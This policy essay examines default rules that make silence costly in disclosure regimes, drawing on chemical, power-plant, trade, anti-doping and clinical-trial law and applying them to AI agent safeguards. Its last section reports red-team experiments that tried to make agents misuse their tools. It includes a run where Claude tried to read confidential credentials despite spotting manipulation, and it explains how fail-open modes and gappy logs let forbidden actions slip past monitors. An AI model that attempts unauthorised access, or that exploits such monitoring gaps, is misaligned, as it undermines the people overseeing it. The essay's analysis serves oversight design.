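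Grossman suggests warranties as a way round this. Buyers may find it hard to judge how well a car is built, but they can easily tell if it breaks down. A seller can therefore offer to cover breakdowns, and buyers can be suspicious of one that offers less than full cover. An AI developer might likewise promise compensation if its agents get out of a test environment and damage someone else's systems. This would work only if somebody noticed the event and could trace it to the developer. Grossman's model also assumes that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the product's quality, whereas the chance of an AI incident also depends a good deal on what users do.

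The remaining weakness is how the reader interprets silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory test of unravelling that used a simple game. A sender with private information could disclose or withhold it, and a receiver then acted on the disclosure or the silence. If unravelling had worked fully, senders would have gained nothing by withholding information.

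Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was strongly related to how they said they expected receivers to act, and on average those expectations were right. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence, at least without repeated feedback.

In the three-developer example, readers like these might assume a silent developer scored 50, and the developer that scored 30 would then gain 20 points by hiding its score. Professional regulators may be warier than people playing a laboratory game, but customers and journalists probably aren't, and they see even less of what companies withhold.

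The part about feedback suggests that when an overseer eventually learns what a silent company had withheld, it could easily publish the answer next to the original blank, so that readers learn, case by case, how often silence had meant bad news. Announcing the default rule in advance would also help, since a company that can predict when readers will be lenient can presumably also predict when they will be strict.

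### Penalty defaults

An overseer can write a rule that assumes something bad enough about silent companies that they would rather speak, so it need not wait for readers to become more suspicious. This is a *penalty default*. An adverse default or a halting default can serve as one if it leaves the company worse off than an honest declaration would.

The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner introduced the term in a 1989 article about contracts. Contracts always have gaps, and the traditional advice to courts was to fill them with whatever the parties would have agreed on if they had thought about it. Ayres and Gertner argued that it is sometimes better to fill a gap with a provision that at least one party would dislike, because that party then has a reason to raise the subject, which reveals what it knows.

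The standard example is *Hadley v. Baxendale*, an English case from 1854 in which a carrier was late delivering a mill's broken shaft. Under its rule, a customer who would lose an unusual amount from a late delivery can recover the unusual part only if the carrier knew of the risk when they made the contract. A customer with a lot at stake therefore has a reason to tell the carrier, who can then take extra care and charge for it.

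*Information-Forcing Environmental Regulation* (Karkkainen, 2006) applies the idea to regulation. The regulator sets a harsh background requirement but lets a company escape it by getting approval for an alternative, which should ideally protect the environment at least as well. Karkkainen discusses five examples from American environmental law and argues that such rules can get companies to investigate and fix problems as well as disclose them. The rules suit a regulator that knows too little to write detailed requirements for each company, and most AI regulators are in that position.

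*A Penalty Default Approach to Preemptive Harm Disclosure and Mitigation* (Yew and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) applies penalty defaults to AI systems to get harms disclosed and reduced before they happen. A simple version might limit every new model to a small number of users until its developer submits an acceptable safety case. Developers with safe models would then want to prove it quickly, and the regulator would not need to know in advance what might be wrong with each model.

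### What can go wrong with a penalty default

A company may prefer to stay silent and take the penalty. Adler (1999), in *The Questionable Ascent of Hadley v. Baxendale*, argues that the usual account of the case overlooks this because it treats the loss from a broken contract as certain. But a risky customer is more *likely* to suffer a loss, including an ordinary one, so if it identifies itself, the carrier will charge it more for ordinary cover as well as for the extra cover it wants.

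Suppose a carrier pays an average of $2 per shipment in ordinary compensation to careful customers and $8 to risky ones. If there are equal numbers of each and the carrier cannot tell them apart, it charges everyone $5. A risky customer also has unusual losses averaging $2 per shipment, which the default does not cover. If the customer declares its risk, it gets full cover for $10. If it stays silent, it pays $5 and bears the $2 in unusual losses as a penalty, for a total of $7, which is $3 less than declaring.

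An AI developer could reason the same way. If it declares that its model has crossed a capability threshold, the regulator may start looking harder at everything else it does. The developer might prefer to pay a known penalty for staying silent than to attract that attention.

Staying silent also becomes more attractive as other risky customers leave the silent group. If only one silent customer in six is risky, the carrier's average cost falls to $3 per shipment, and silence costs the remaining risky customer only $5. Adler points out that some risky parties may therefore speak while others stay silent, and that a lawmaker may not be able to predict which ones will speak. Adler writes that working out whether a penalty default will succeed "could be a heroic task".

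Unravelling happens when safe companies disclose, because each disclosure makes the remaining silent companies look worse. A rule that relies on dangerous companies to come forward has the opposite effect, since each disclosure makes the silent ones look better. An overseer should therefore, where it can, ask companies to show that they are safe rather than to admit that they are dangerous. For example, it could presume that any developer with a very large computing budget is above the legal threshold unless the developer shows otherwise. This would mean more paperwork for companies below the threshold, which is another reason to keep the form short.

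The severity of the default also matters. If an overseer presumes that a silent developer has five faults, a developer with three will declare them, but a developer with thirty will stay silent. Presuming the worst *plausible* facts mostly solves this problem, though it also makes mistakes more harmful to innocent companies.

Courts often read ambiguous wording in an insurance policy against the insurer that wrote it, which ought to encourage insurers to write clearly. But according to Boardman (2013), in *Penalty Default Rules in Insurance Law*, the incentive is weak if insurers don't mind the penalty, because it falls equally on their competitors and their customers end up paying for it. The same could happen if every leading AI developer withheld the same document, paid the same fee and raised its prices. A limit on user numbers would be a stronger incentive to disclose, since the first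 developer to get it lifted could take customers from the others.

In a 2006 symposium in the *Florida State University Law Review* (volume 33, number 3), Eric Posner argued that contract law contains no penalty defaults, and the economist Eric Maskin questioned whether they have a sound theoretical rationale. Ayres replied that they do exist and should. Posner's objection matters little for a new AI rule, because its drafters can create a penalty default whether or not contract law has one. Maskin's matters more, and together with Adler's it is a good reason to check whether fewer parties stay silent after the rule takes effect.

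### Why a duty to disclose can discourage testing

All these rules depend on a company having information to disclose. A company can also avoid bad news by not looking for it, and a duty to disclose can make that more attractive. In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) found, oddly, that a seller will decline to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory.

This is because the duty to disclose changes what customers infer from silence. Suppose a developer has not tested its model, which is equally likely to score 90, 60 or 30. When disclosure is voluntary, suspicious customers think the developer could have tested the model and hidden the result, so they treat silence as a 30. If the developer tests and publishes, it will get 60 on average, so it will run the test as long as the test costs less than the extra 30 points are worth to it.

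If the law requires developers to publish any result they have, and customers trust them to obey, customers will assume that a silent developer has no result, where before they would have suspected a bad one. They will rate it at the average, 60, which is also what it could expect from testing. Since the test costs money, the developer skips it.

The argument shows that a duty to disclose is incomplete without a duty to investigate. SB 53's duty to summarise "any assessment" of internal use has this gap. The argument does not show that disclosure should be voluntary, because the case for voluntary disclosure depends on customers always assuming the worst, and Jin and colleagues found that many people do not.

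Environmental law has had the same problem for decades. Wagner (2004), in *Commons Ignorance*, argues that American laws generally failed to require companies to assess the harm their activities might do, and then imposed extra regulation on those that did. Companies were already inclined to stay silent about such harm, and the laws did nothing to counteract that.

A company with no duty to look for problems can save money by not testing. Suppose a test costs 3 and has an even chance of finding a problem whose consequences would cost the company 10. Reporting the result costs 2 whether or not the test finds a problem. Testing and declaring then costs 3 + 2 + 5 = 10 on average. If the law punishes only companies that *knew* of a problem and hid it, a company that never tests pays nothing, however high the penalty. Raising the penalty may even discourage testing, because a company that finds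 a problem then risks a larger punishment.

If the default applies to the missing test result itself, the company can no longer avoid it by staying ignorant. When the overseer has a one in four chance of noticing that the result is missing, *A* has to exceed 40. If the result is due at a visible moment, such as a model's release, the overseer will nearly always notice, and *A* only has to be a little over 10.

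Compulsory testing costs money even for companies whose systems turn out to be fine, and it may not always be worth imposing. Matthews and Postlewaite show that even buyers are sometimes better off not knowing a product's quality when they buy it. Their analysis covers buyers and sellers, but an AI incident can harm people who are neither. The case for compulsory testing is strongest where that harm could be large.

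The overseer also needs to specify the test. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2018) studies sellers who can choose what to test for and whether to publish the result. It concludes that simple pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate the market, and that a higher standard could give buyers better information while reducing wasteful spending on tests. A pass shows that a model reached the pass mark but not by how much it exceeded it, and a company free to choose may prefer a low one. An AI regulator could set the pass mark itself and ask for the actual scores, including those from any earlier failed attempts.

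## Default rules used in other fields

Regulators in other fields have written default rules for silence for decades, and some are much harsher than anything in current AI law. The five below come from chemicals, power generation, trade, sport and medicine. There is little evidence on how well they work except in medicine, where the rule is the weakest of the five and researchers have studied its failures in detail.

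### Chemicals: no data, no market

REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, contains a halting default. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006) aims for a high level of protection for health and the environment. Under Article 5, titled *No data, no market*, nobody may manufacture a substance in the EU or put it on the market unless it has been registered where the law requires this. To register a substance, a company sends the European Chemicals Agency a dossier on the substance's properties and uses.

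The agency does not have to prove that an unregistered chemical is dangerous, or argue about the size of a fine. The company has no legal product until it files, and its customers can ask for the registration number. (American food law, by contrast, lets a company decide for itself that some ingredients need no approval.)

The EU phased the rule in, however, rather than halting the whole industry at once. Companies had staged deadlines for chemicals already on the market, the last of them in 2018, eleven years after the law took effect. By then they had registered more than 20,000 substances, so the rule did get companies to file documents.

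It was less successful at getting good dossiers. The agency first checks only that a dossier is complete, and the law expressly excludes data quality from this check. A company that hears nothing for three weeks may go ahead, so the default for the agency's own silence favours the company. The agency examines quality later, and only in a sample of dossiers. The law originally required a sample of at least 5%, and the EU raised this minimum to 20% in 2020. These checks have repeatedly found that required safety information was missing. The agency usually responds by demanding more data by a deadline, and the company generally keeps selling in the meantime.

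Suppose a full set of tests costs a company 10 and a thin dossier costs 2, but the company has to pay the other 8 if the agency examines the thin dossier. The thin dossier then costs 2.4 on average with a 5% chance of examination and 3.6 with a 20% chance. Even if the agency examined every dossier, the thin one would cost 10, the same as the full one, and the company would pay most of it later. More checking therefore cannot make the full dossier cheaper than the thin one unless a bad dossier also brings a penalty or takes the product off the market.

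A rule that halts an AI release until the developer submits a safety case would have the same weakness if any document with the right headings were enough to lift the halt. Some offshore regulators avoid this by assessing the safety case before work starts.

### Power plants: filling gaps with pessimistic numbers

Many American power plants must continuously measure the pollution in their chimneys. Under the federal sulphur dioxide programme, a plant must surrender one allowance for every ton it emits, and it can sell the allowances it doesn't need. If missing readings counted as zero, a plant could save money by not repairing a broken monitor.

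The regulation, known as Part 75, instead requires the operator to fill in every missing hour with a substitute value. That value depends on how long the gap lasts and how reliable the monitor has been, according to *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate* in the eCFR, which carries the rule's text online. The operator must keep a running percentage of the hours with valid data, according to the eCFR's *Determination of monitor data availability for standard missing data procedures*.

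Suppose a sulphur dioxide monitor fails for 30 hours. The readings just before and after the gap average 200 parts per million (ppm). In the last 720 hours of valid data, one reading in ten was above 300 ppm, one in twenty was above 350, and the highest was 500. The plant could emit at most 1,000 ppm, given the sulphur in its fuel. Suppose also that actual emissions stayed at 200 ppm throughout the gap, which for this plant means one ton an hour, or 30 tons in total. The thresholds below come from the regulation, but the readings are invented.

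| Hours with valid data | Substitute for a 30-hour gap | Value in the example | Tons the plant must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours | 300 ppm | 45 |
| 90% to under 95% | 95th percentile of the last 720 valid hours | 350 ppm | 52.5 |
| 80% to under 90% | Highest reading in the last 720 valid hours | 500 ppm | 75 |
| Under 80% | Maximum potential concentration | 1,000 ppm | 150 |

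(In the first two rows, the operator must use the average of the readings before and after the gap if that is higher.)

The rules are more lenient for short gaps. If the monitor has worked at least 95% of the time, the operator can fill a gap of up to 24 hours with the average of the readings on either side. With availability between 90% and 95%, the limit is eight hours. Below 90%, even a one-hour gap must be filled with the highest recent reading or a higher value. When a gap exceeds the limit, the higher value applies to all of it, so at 95% availability a 24-hour gap at the example plant counts as 24 tons and a 25-hour gap counts as 37.5. This gives the operator a strong reason to repair a broken monitor within a day.

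Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), an operator can avoid substitution altogether by running a certified backup monitor. A plant can also enter a lower value if it shows that its equipment for removing sulphur dioxide was working during the gap. Suppose the highest recent reading with the equipment working was 400 ppm. With availability between 80% and 90%, the plant can enter 400 instead of 500. Below 80%, it can enter 1.25 times 400, which is 500, instead of 1,000, unless the maximum it would expect with the equipment running is higher than 500. The harsh value is therefore a *rebuttable presumption*, an assumption that stands until the affected party shows otherwise.

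Whoever writes such a rule has to work out whether a high or a low value is the pessimistic one. Plants use oxygen readings to calculate how much fuel they burn, and less oxygen in the chimney implies more fuel, so Part 75 replaces missing oxygen readings with low values.

The lenient rule for short gaps can understate emissions. Suppose an operator expects emissions to rise to 600 ppm for six hours. If the monitor is off for those hours, the operator enters 200 ppm and reports 12 fewer tons. Doing this on purpose would be illegal, but no one could tell from the substituted figures. The main protection is that every missing hour lowers the plant's availability. A plant that runs all year can lose 438 hours of data before its availability falls below 95%.

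We can't tell from the regulation's text whether the rule makes monitors work better. It has one practical advantage over the other four rules: the plant's own data system calculates the substitute value automatically, so the regulator doesn't have to establish why the reading is missing, choose a punishment or win a hearing.

### Trade: adverse inferences about silent exporters

An exporter is *dumping* when it sells goods abroad for less than their normal value, which is usually the price at home. The US Department of Commerce calculates a dumping margin for each exporter it investigates, and importers pay a duty based on that margin. Most of the information the department needs is in the exporter's accounts, so an exporter with a large margin has a reason to withhold it.

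The U.S. Code's *Determinations on basis of facts available* sets out two steps for dealing with missing answers. The department uses other "facts available" if necessary information is missing, or if a party withholds it, sends it late, impedes the case or supplies data that officials cannot verify. It may choose facts that are adverse to the exporter only if it also finds that the exporter failed to cooperate "to the best of its ability". In principle, the department should therefore use neutral facts for an exporter that never kept the records.

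The adverse facts can come from earlier decisions, other material on the record, or the petition that started the case, which is usually filed by the exporter's American competitors. The department must check such second-hand information against independent sources where practicable, unless the information is a margin from an earlier stage of the same proceeding. Since 2015 the law has also expressly allowed the department to pick the highest available rate without estimating what rate the exporter would have received if it had cooperated.

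The purpose is to stop a party from getting "a more favorable result by failing to cooperate", according to a legal text on the U.S. Court of International Trade's website. That is close to the condition for a penalty default, but an exporter whose true margin is above the highest available rate still does better by saying nothing.

In one case, an exporter called China Kingdom submitted information after the deadline, and Commerce refused to use any of the company's data relevant to the duty. In 2003 Commerce gave it a rate of 223.01%, the highest for any exporter in that review. But in 2007 the U.S. Court of International Trade ruled that Commerce had not properly supported its decision to use facts available, and had exceeded its authority in how it rejected the exporter's data.

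The World Trade Organization's Anti-Dumping Agreement limits how its members can treat silent exporters. Investigators must tell an exporter what information they want and warn it that they may decide on the facts available if it does not reply. They should not reject imperfect information from an exporter that did its best, and they must explain why they reject evidence and let the exporter respond. If they rely on second-hand information, they must use "special circumspection". Under the agreement, an exporter that withholds information may end up with a worse result than one that cooperates. But WTO rulings have treated the facts available as a reasonable replacement for the missing ones, not as a way to punish the exporter, which is hard to reconcile with letting investigators freely choose the highest rate.

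It is hard to measure how often the rule persuades an exporter to respond, because the margin a silent exporter would have received can only be calculated from accounts it hasn't disclosed. An AI regulator could copy the rule's safeguards by making a specific request, warning the developer what it will assume if it gets no answer, and reserving the adverse assumption for developers that could have answered and didn't.

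### Sport: refusing the test is itself a violation

Under the World Anti-Doping Agency's *World Anti-Doping Code*, evading a drug test is a violation in its own right, and so is refusing or failing to give a sample, after proper notification, without a "compelling justification". Anti-doping bodies therefore don't have to infer from the missing sample that the athlete had taken something.

The anti-doping body still has the burden of proof, to a standard higher than "more likely than not" but lower than "beyond reasonable doubt". But it only has to prove that an official notified the athlete and that the athlete did not give a sample. It does not have to prove what the sample would have contained. Under the Code, evading or refusing a test is intentional, while an athlete can fail to submit to one through negligence alone.

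Testers also need to find athletes without warning, so leading athletes belong to a *registered testing pool* and have to file details of where they will be. Any combination of three missed tests or filing failures within twelve months is a violation.

Allowing two failures protects people who make honest mistakes. Suppose testers visit an athlete six times a year and the athlete has a 5% chance of accidentally missing each visit. The chance of missing at least three is about 0.2%. If a single miss were a violation, the athlete would have a 26% chance of committing one. An athlete who deliberately misses half the visits has a 66% chance of reaching three. Because accidents rarely add up to three misses, the regulator does not need to know why an athlete missed any particular visit.

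An athlete can also exploit the two spare misses, and one who needs to avoid testers for only a few days a year might never reach three. Under the 2021 Code, the standard ban is four years for refusing a test, the same as for intentional doping, but two years for whereabouts failures. An athlete who expects to fail a test therefore gains nothing by refusing it but may gain by not being at home, unless the anti-doping body can prove deliberate evasion.

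It is hard to tell from the number of violations whether the rule deters doping. A fall in missed tests could mean that athletes have become more careful, or that testers have made fewer visits.

For AI, the equivalent of a refused sample would be a developer that declines to let an evaluator test a model after formal notice. The law could treat the refusal as a breach without presuming that the model is dangerous. Three late or missing reports in a year could also be a breach, which would penalize persistent silence but not a single administrative mistake. The Code limits this approach. Under one of its comments, merely failing to cooperate with an investigation does not count as tampering, although it may lead to other discipline.

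### Medicine: a public register and no fines

American law requires the results of many clinical trials of drugs and medical devices to be posted on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public database, normally within a year of the trial's main completion date. Extensions are available in some cases. Anyone can check whether a trial's results are there. The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* publishes a regularly updated list of overdue trials and ranks their sponsors.

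The maximum fine for silence is $15,107 a day, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Sends Notices to More Than 2,200 Sponsors Regarding Unpublished Clinical Trial* (2026). That is about $5.5 million a year for one trial, more than five times the maximum for a violation of California's SB 53.

Many sponsors still do not report their results. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2026) found no results for 29.6% of the trials that were past their deadline and very likely to be covered by the reporting rules. The agency did not disclose the period it had examined, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026). In early 2021 the figure was a little over 30%, and about 60% of trials missed the deadline, according to estimates cited by Ramachandran, Morten and Ross (2021) in *Strengthening the FDA's Enforcement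 of ClinicalTrials.gov Reporting Requirements*. The two counts may not cover the same kinds of trials, but they show little sign of much improvement in five years. Earlier, more sponsors had posted results after clearer rules took effect in 2017, according to Tidmarsh's *FDA Focuses on Closing the Clinical Trial Reporting Gap for Research Integrity*.

The FDA enforces the reporting of trial results in three stages. It first sends a "pre-notice", which gives the sponsor 30 days before the agency looks at the trial again. If the results are still missing, it can issue a formal notice of noncompliance, and it can seek a fine if the sponsor does not comply within another 30 days. By April 2026, it had sent 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021, according to *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026). In July, the enforcement table on the FDA's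 *ClinicalTrials.gov* page showed no fine for any of the eight. The FDA sent noncompliance letters to two more companies in October, according to *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026).

The evidence suggests that reporting depends more on how many letters the FDA sends than on fines. Ramachandran and colleagues obtained every pre-notice the FDA had sent up to April 2021. Of the 57 about missing results, more than 90% had led the recipient to report by August 2021, typically in about three weeks. All three sponsors that had received formal notices by then reported within a month. The FDA chose which sponsors to write to, so others might respond less readily.

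Few sponsors ever receive a pre-notice. Between April 2021 and April 2026, the FDA sent about 35 a year. At that rate, it would need more than 80 years to write to the sponsors of the 3,000 or so trials that appeared to be missing results in March 2026, even if no more became late. In the earlier formula, *A* is large on paper, but *q*, the chance that the overseer notices and acts, is close to zero.

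Campaigners asked the FDA to send at least 250 pre-notices a year and to fine sponsors that ignored its formal notices. In its reply, FDA (2024) refused to commit to either but agreed to publish the pre-notices. It said staff must check confidential documents by hand to confirm that a trial is covered, because no software can do this reliably. To impose a fine, the agency has to prove the violation, arrange for witnesses and offer a hearing before a judge, after which the sponsor can appeal twice.

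The database also does not show which studies must report. It has more than 500,000 studies, but the law exempts most of them. Fewer than 15% of those that started between January 2017 and January 2023 appeared to be covered by it (Califf, Cutler and colleagues, 2025, *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*). A blank on the public page may therefore mean either a breach or no duty to report, and the FDA has to establish which before it can act.

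People who know the system disagree about why sponsors stay silent. Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner at the time of the 2026 announcement, accused companies of suppressing bad results. Wicks and Clissold, writing on a law blog, think most lapses come from staff turnover, missed deadlines and unclear responsibility, and sometimes from the sponsor no longer existing. Tidmarsh reports that large companies do better than academic medical centres, and suggests this is because they have dedicated staff. The quick response to letters fits administrative failure better than suppression, since a sponsor determined to bury a result would probably need more than a reminder. Suppression is still possible, because a sponsor may hide a result only until someone asks for it.

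On 30 March 2026 the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers at once, a step that takes less work than issuing pre-notices. A count of how many of their trials now have results would be valuable to any regulator with a small staff and many parties that have not reported.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds many of the trials, has more leverage because it can withhold grants. It historically declined to use its enforcement powers, but has since sent grantees more than 300 letters about possible noncompliance, according to *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*.

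### What each rule would need in AI

| Field | What silence triggers | How a party escapes | Evidence that it works | What an AI version would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals (REACH) | No right to make or sell the substance | File a registration dossier | Companies filed for over 20,000 substances, but many dossiers had gaps | Power to stop a release, and a check on quality |
| Power plants (Part 75) | Substitute readings that get harsher as more data goes missing | Repair the monitor, run a backup, or show that pollution controls worked | Clear incentive, but little direct evidence of its effect | A quantity with a known range and a reliable record |
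| Trade (facts available) | Possible use of the highest available rate | Answer as fully as possible | Hard to measure; courts can overturn harsh decisions | Specific requests, and evidence from comparable companies |
| Sport (anti-doping) | A violation for refusing a test, or for three whereabouts failures in a year | Take the test, or show a compelling justification | Refusal is simple to prove, but the effect on doping is unclear | A list of covered companies and a right to test |
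| Medicine (ClinicalTrials.gov) | A visible gap, then letters and possible fines | Post the results | 29.6% of trials very likely to be covered have none, but most early pre-notices worked | A list of who must report, and staff to follow up |

The anti-doping rule depends most on knowing who it covers. Testers know which athletes are in the pool because a sports body put the athletes there and notified them. The FDA, by contrast, has to work out from confidential files whether each trial was covered. An AI regulator could copy the testing pool by naming the developers it expects to hear from and notifying each one. A developer that disagreed would have to object at the start, which is much better than arguing about coverage after a report fails to arrive.

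Graduated substitution needs a measurable quantity, so it does not suit a missing safety case, but it might suit gaps in an AI agent's activity logs. If a company had complete logs for 97% of its agents' working hours, the regulator could fill a short gap with the rate of forbidden actions in the hours on either side, and a longer one with a rate from the company's worst recent hours. The harshest tier would be harder to design. A power plant cannot emit more sulphur than its fuel contains, but the harm AI agents can do in an unlogged hour has no comparable physical limit. The regulator might have to halt the agents instead of applying that tier.

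A halt works only if the regulator or governing body can credibly exclude a company or person from something they need. Chemical companies need access to the EU market, and athletes need access to competitions. A regulator may be able to keep a developer from selling a hosted model in its territory, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, and it may not know about one that a company uses only internally. For those systems, a duty to accept testing would be more practical than a ban on sales, if the regulator knows which companies to test.

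A new AI regulator may have an incomplete list of companies, nothing it can measure and no power to halt anything, but it can still write to every company on the list and publish the letters. The FDA's early pre-notices suggest that this could bring in many of the missing declarations, as long as the letters reach more than a small fraction of the silent companies.

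## AI agents that do not say whether they block or only observe

An AI agent acts through *tool calls*, which are requests to other software to send an email, change a record or run a command. Companies that deploy agents can forbid some calls and add safeguards that check each one. In an *enforcing deployment*, the safeguards block forbidden calls. In an *observing deployment*, they record forbidden calls but let them through.

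A deployment that blocks forbidden actions can have the same written rules and similar logs as one that only observes them, so an outsider may not be able to tell them apart. The difference determines what counts as a failure. If an agent makes a forbidden payment, the deployment has failed if its owner said it would block such payments, but not if its owner said it would only log them and it logged this one. When a company has not said which kind it runs, the overseer needs a default.

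### Before the action or after it

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) calls the timing of the check the most consequential decision in building such a system. A system that checks before the agent acts can stop a forbidden action, while one that only reads the log afterwards can raise an alarm but cannot meet a legal requirement to prevent the action. The paper treats checking afterwards as a fallback, but sometimes it is the only choice. For example, a company that rents an agent from a supplier may receive the logs but have no way to interrupt the agent.

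Other companies choose to observe. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) describes Oathpost, Shaw's own system for checking agents' tool calls. Its observe mode lets a company try out new rules without disrupting work. This is a sensible precaution, because safeguards also block harmless actions. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of another checker, which stopped all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set but also flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. It typically added only 8.3 milliseconds to a call, so speed is little reason to avoid blocking.

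Some safeguards block only after the action has happened, by withholding the result from the agent. This may keep private data out of the agent's answer, but it cannot reverse a payment. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) warns that users will misread "enforcement enabled" if a product can only withhold results.

An enforcing deployment can also stop enforcing when something breaks. In Oathpost, each role (a named set of permissions, such as "analyst") has a *fail mode*, which determines what happens if the checker does not respond. One setting refuses the action, and the other, which is the default even for enforcing roles, allows it and raises an alert. A company could therefore truthfully say that its agents run in enforce mode even though a forbidden payment could go through during an outage.

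### What blocking changed in an experiment

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) compared agents with no safeguards, safeguards that only observe, and safeguards that enforce. They tested six models in February 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, all of which now have successors. The agents had simulated tools in six fields, including finance, law and pharmaceuticals, which returned invented personal data.

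In each field, the researchers used seven scenarios designed to get the agent to misuse its tools and, for comparison, two with legitimate requests. They also varied the agent's standing instructions and the wording of the requests. They ran every combination three times, which gave 17,420 usable results. An agent had no indication that safeguards were present until they denied one of its calls.

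Blocking did not detectably reduce the number of attempts. For each model, the share of runs without a forbidden attempt differed by at most 4.5 percentage points between runs with enforcing safeguards and runs with no safeguards. The experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 10 to 13 points, so blocking may have had a small deterrent effect. Observing made no detectable difference either.

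Blocking did reduce leaks, meaning runs in which the agent made a forbidden call and then included personal data in its answer. With neutral instructions, leaks fell for all six models, by 6 to 31 percentage points. The enforcing safeguards also removed personal data from what the tools returned, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from blocking alone.

These results suggest that an overseer cannot tell from the number of attempts whether a deployment blocks or only observes, since an agent may make about as many either way. The overseer has to look at how many attempts succeeded.

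One run also shows why an agent's own caution is a poor substitute for a block. In its written reasoning, Claude identified a request as an attempt to manipulate it, but then proposed to "let the access controls handle" whether the user had permission, and tried to read four confidential credentials. The safeguards were set to block, so they stopped the attempt. If they had only been observing, it would have gone through, even though Claude was relying on them to prevent unauthorized access.

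### One log and three verdicts

Suppose a company gives an overseer its agent's log for one month. The log shows 50 attempts at forbidden actions, of which the agent carried out 20. The company has never said whether its safeguards are supposed to block anything. The overseer could treat the deployment in three ways:

| Treatment | Findings | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Judge it as enforcing | 20 | The safeguards should have stopped all 50 actions and let 20 through |
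| Judge it as observing, with complete logs | 0 | The safeguards only had to record the actions, and all 50 are in the log |
| Leave it out as undeclared | 0 | The overseer has no promise to judge it against |

Under the first treatment, the *enforcement default*, the overseer judges an undeclared deployment as if the company had promised enforcement. No published law, standard or benchmark seems to use this rule, so it is a design option with no track record.

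Existing proposals handle missing information in different ways. *EIO-Agents* (2026), a scheme for evaluating agents, excludes unresolved claims from every denominator, which resembles the third treatment. The system that Kaptein and colleagues propose would refuse to start an agent whose record lacked a purpose, a risk classification or an owner. This is a halting default, but the three required fields do not include the mode.

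The argument for the enforcement default is that without it, a company would benefit from staying silent. A competitor that promised enforcement and has an identical log gets 20 findings, while the silent company would get none. Giving the silent company one finding for the missing declaration would not help much, because it would still have 19 fewer than its competitor.

Before using the number 20, the overseer should find out why the other 30 actions did not happen. A deployment that only observes would normally let all 50 through. The company's safeguards may block actions for some roles and only observe for others, or they may normally block but let actions through during an outage. The 30 may also have failed for unrelated reasons, such as a mail server that was down.

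A detailed log can help distinguish these cases. When an observing role in Oathpost attempts a forbidden action, the log records that the rules would deny the action but that it may proceed. When an action goes ahead because the checker did not respond, the system leaves a marker showing that the action ran without a decision. The totals of 50 and 20 alone would look the same in both cases.

The overseer also needs evidence that the 20 actions took place. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) tested Oathpost's log by crashing, freezing or slowing parts of the system while it handled 155,946 requests. Every decision that reached the requesting software was in the log. But the log also contained decisions that arrived late or not at all, so an entry marked "allowed" did not prove that the action had run. When the checker was slow, 65 actions by observing roles appeared twice because the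 requesting software had stopped waiting and recorded them itself, so an overseer that counted entries would get the wrong total.

An observing deployment should receive zero findings only if its log is complete. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that an auditor must test completeness against a record that the agent does not write, such as the log of a mail gateway that every outgoing email must pass through. Suppose outside records show that the agent carried out 23 forbidden actions, three of which are missing from its own log. The company then has three findings if the deployment is treated as observing and 23 if it is treated as enforcing.

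A log that is protected against tampering can still be missing entries. In a deliberately weakened version of Oathpost, database crashes erased seven decisions that the requesting software had already received. The log still passed its integrity check every time, because nobody had altered the entries that remained.

### Why observing has to cost something

The company can escape its 20 findings by writing one line: "Our safeguards only observe." With complete logs, it is back to zero.

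A declaration that a system only observes is useful if it is true, because customers then know that nothing will stop the agent. But if making it has no drawbacks, any company whose safeguards miss some forbidden actions has a reason to do so. A company could even switch off its blocking to make the declaration true, and a rule that led to this would be worse than no rule. If the safeguards had been stopping 30 of 50 forbidden actions, the company would go from 20 findings to none, while its agent would now carry out all 50.

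A deployment treated as only observing should therefore be excluded from uses where prevention is necessary. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) offers criteria for deciding when a check belongs before the action. The system must be able to detect the action before it happens, the rule must be clear enough to apply, people must be able to tolerate the interruption, and a review afterwards must be too late. The last criterion is the most useful for listing restricted uses. A review next week is too late for a payment, a deleted database or an email to a journalist, but it may be fine for a draft that a colleague will read first.

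The other criteria identify actions that a checker may be unable to block reliably. If such an action could also do irreversible harm, it may be better to withhold the tool from the agent.

A company trying out new rules may need a temporary exception. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, includes a "Restrict" status that allows systems with incomplete evidence to operate only within stated limits, such as on scope, duration and the number of people exposed. For example, an overseer could let a company observe a payments agent for 30 days with a low cap on each payment.

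The exclusion must also apply to companies that say nothing. Suppose a company loses 1 for each finding and 30 if it is excluded from the restricted uses. A company that only observes loses 30 if it declares this. If it stays silent and the overseer only adds the 20 findings, it loses 20, so it does better by staying silent. If the overseer also excludes it, it loses 50, so it does better by declaring.

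An undeclared deployment should therefore be treated as enforcing when the overseer adds up findings, and as observing when the overseer decides what the agent may do. Both rules are adverse defaults, even though they assume opposite modes.

With the same numbers, an observing company could falsely declare itself enforcing, accept the 20 findings and keep the uses worth 30. A deployment declared as enforcing that repeatedly fails to enforce must therefore lose access to the restricted uses until the company fixes the safeguards, in addition to any penalty for the false declaration.

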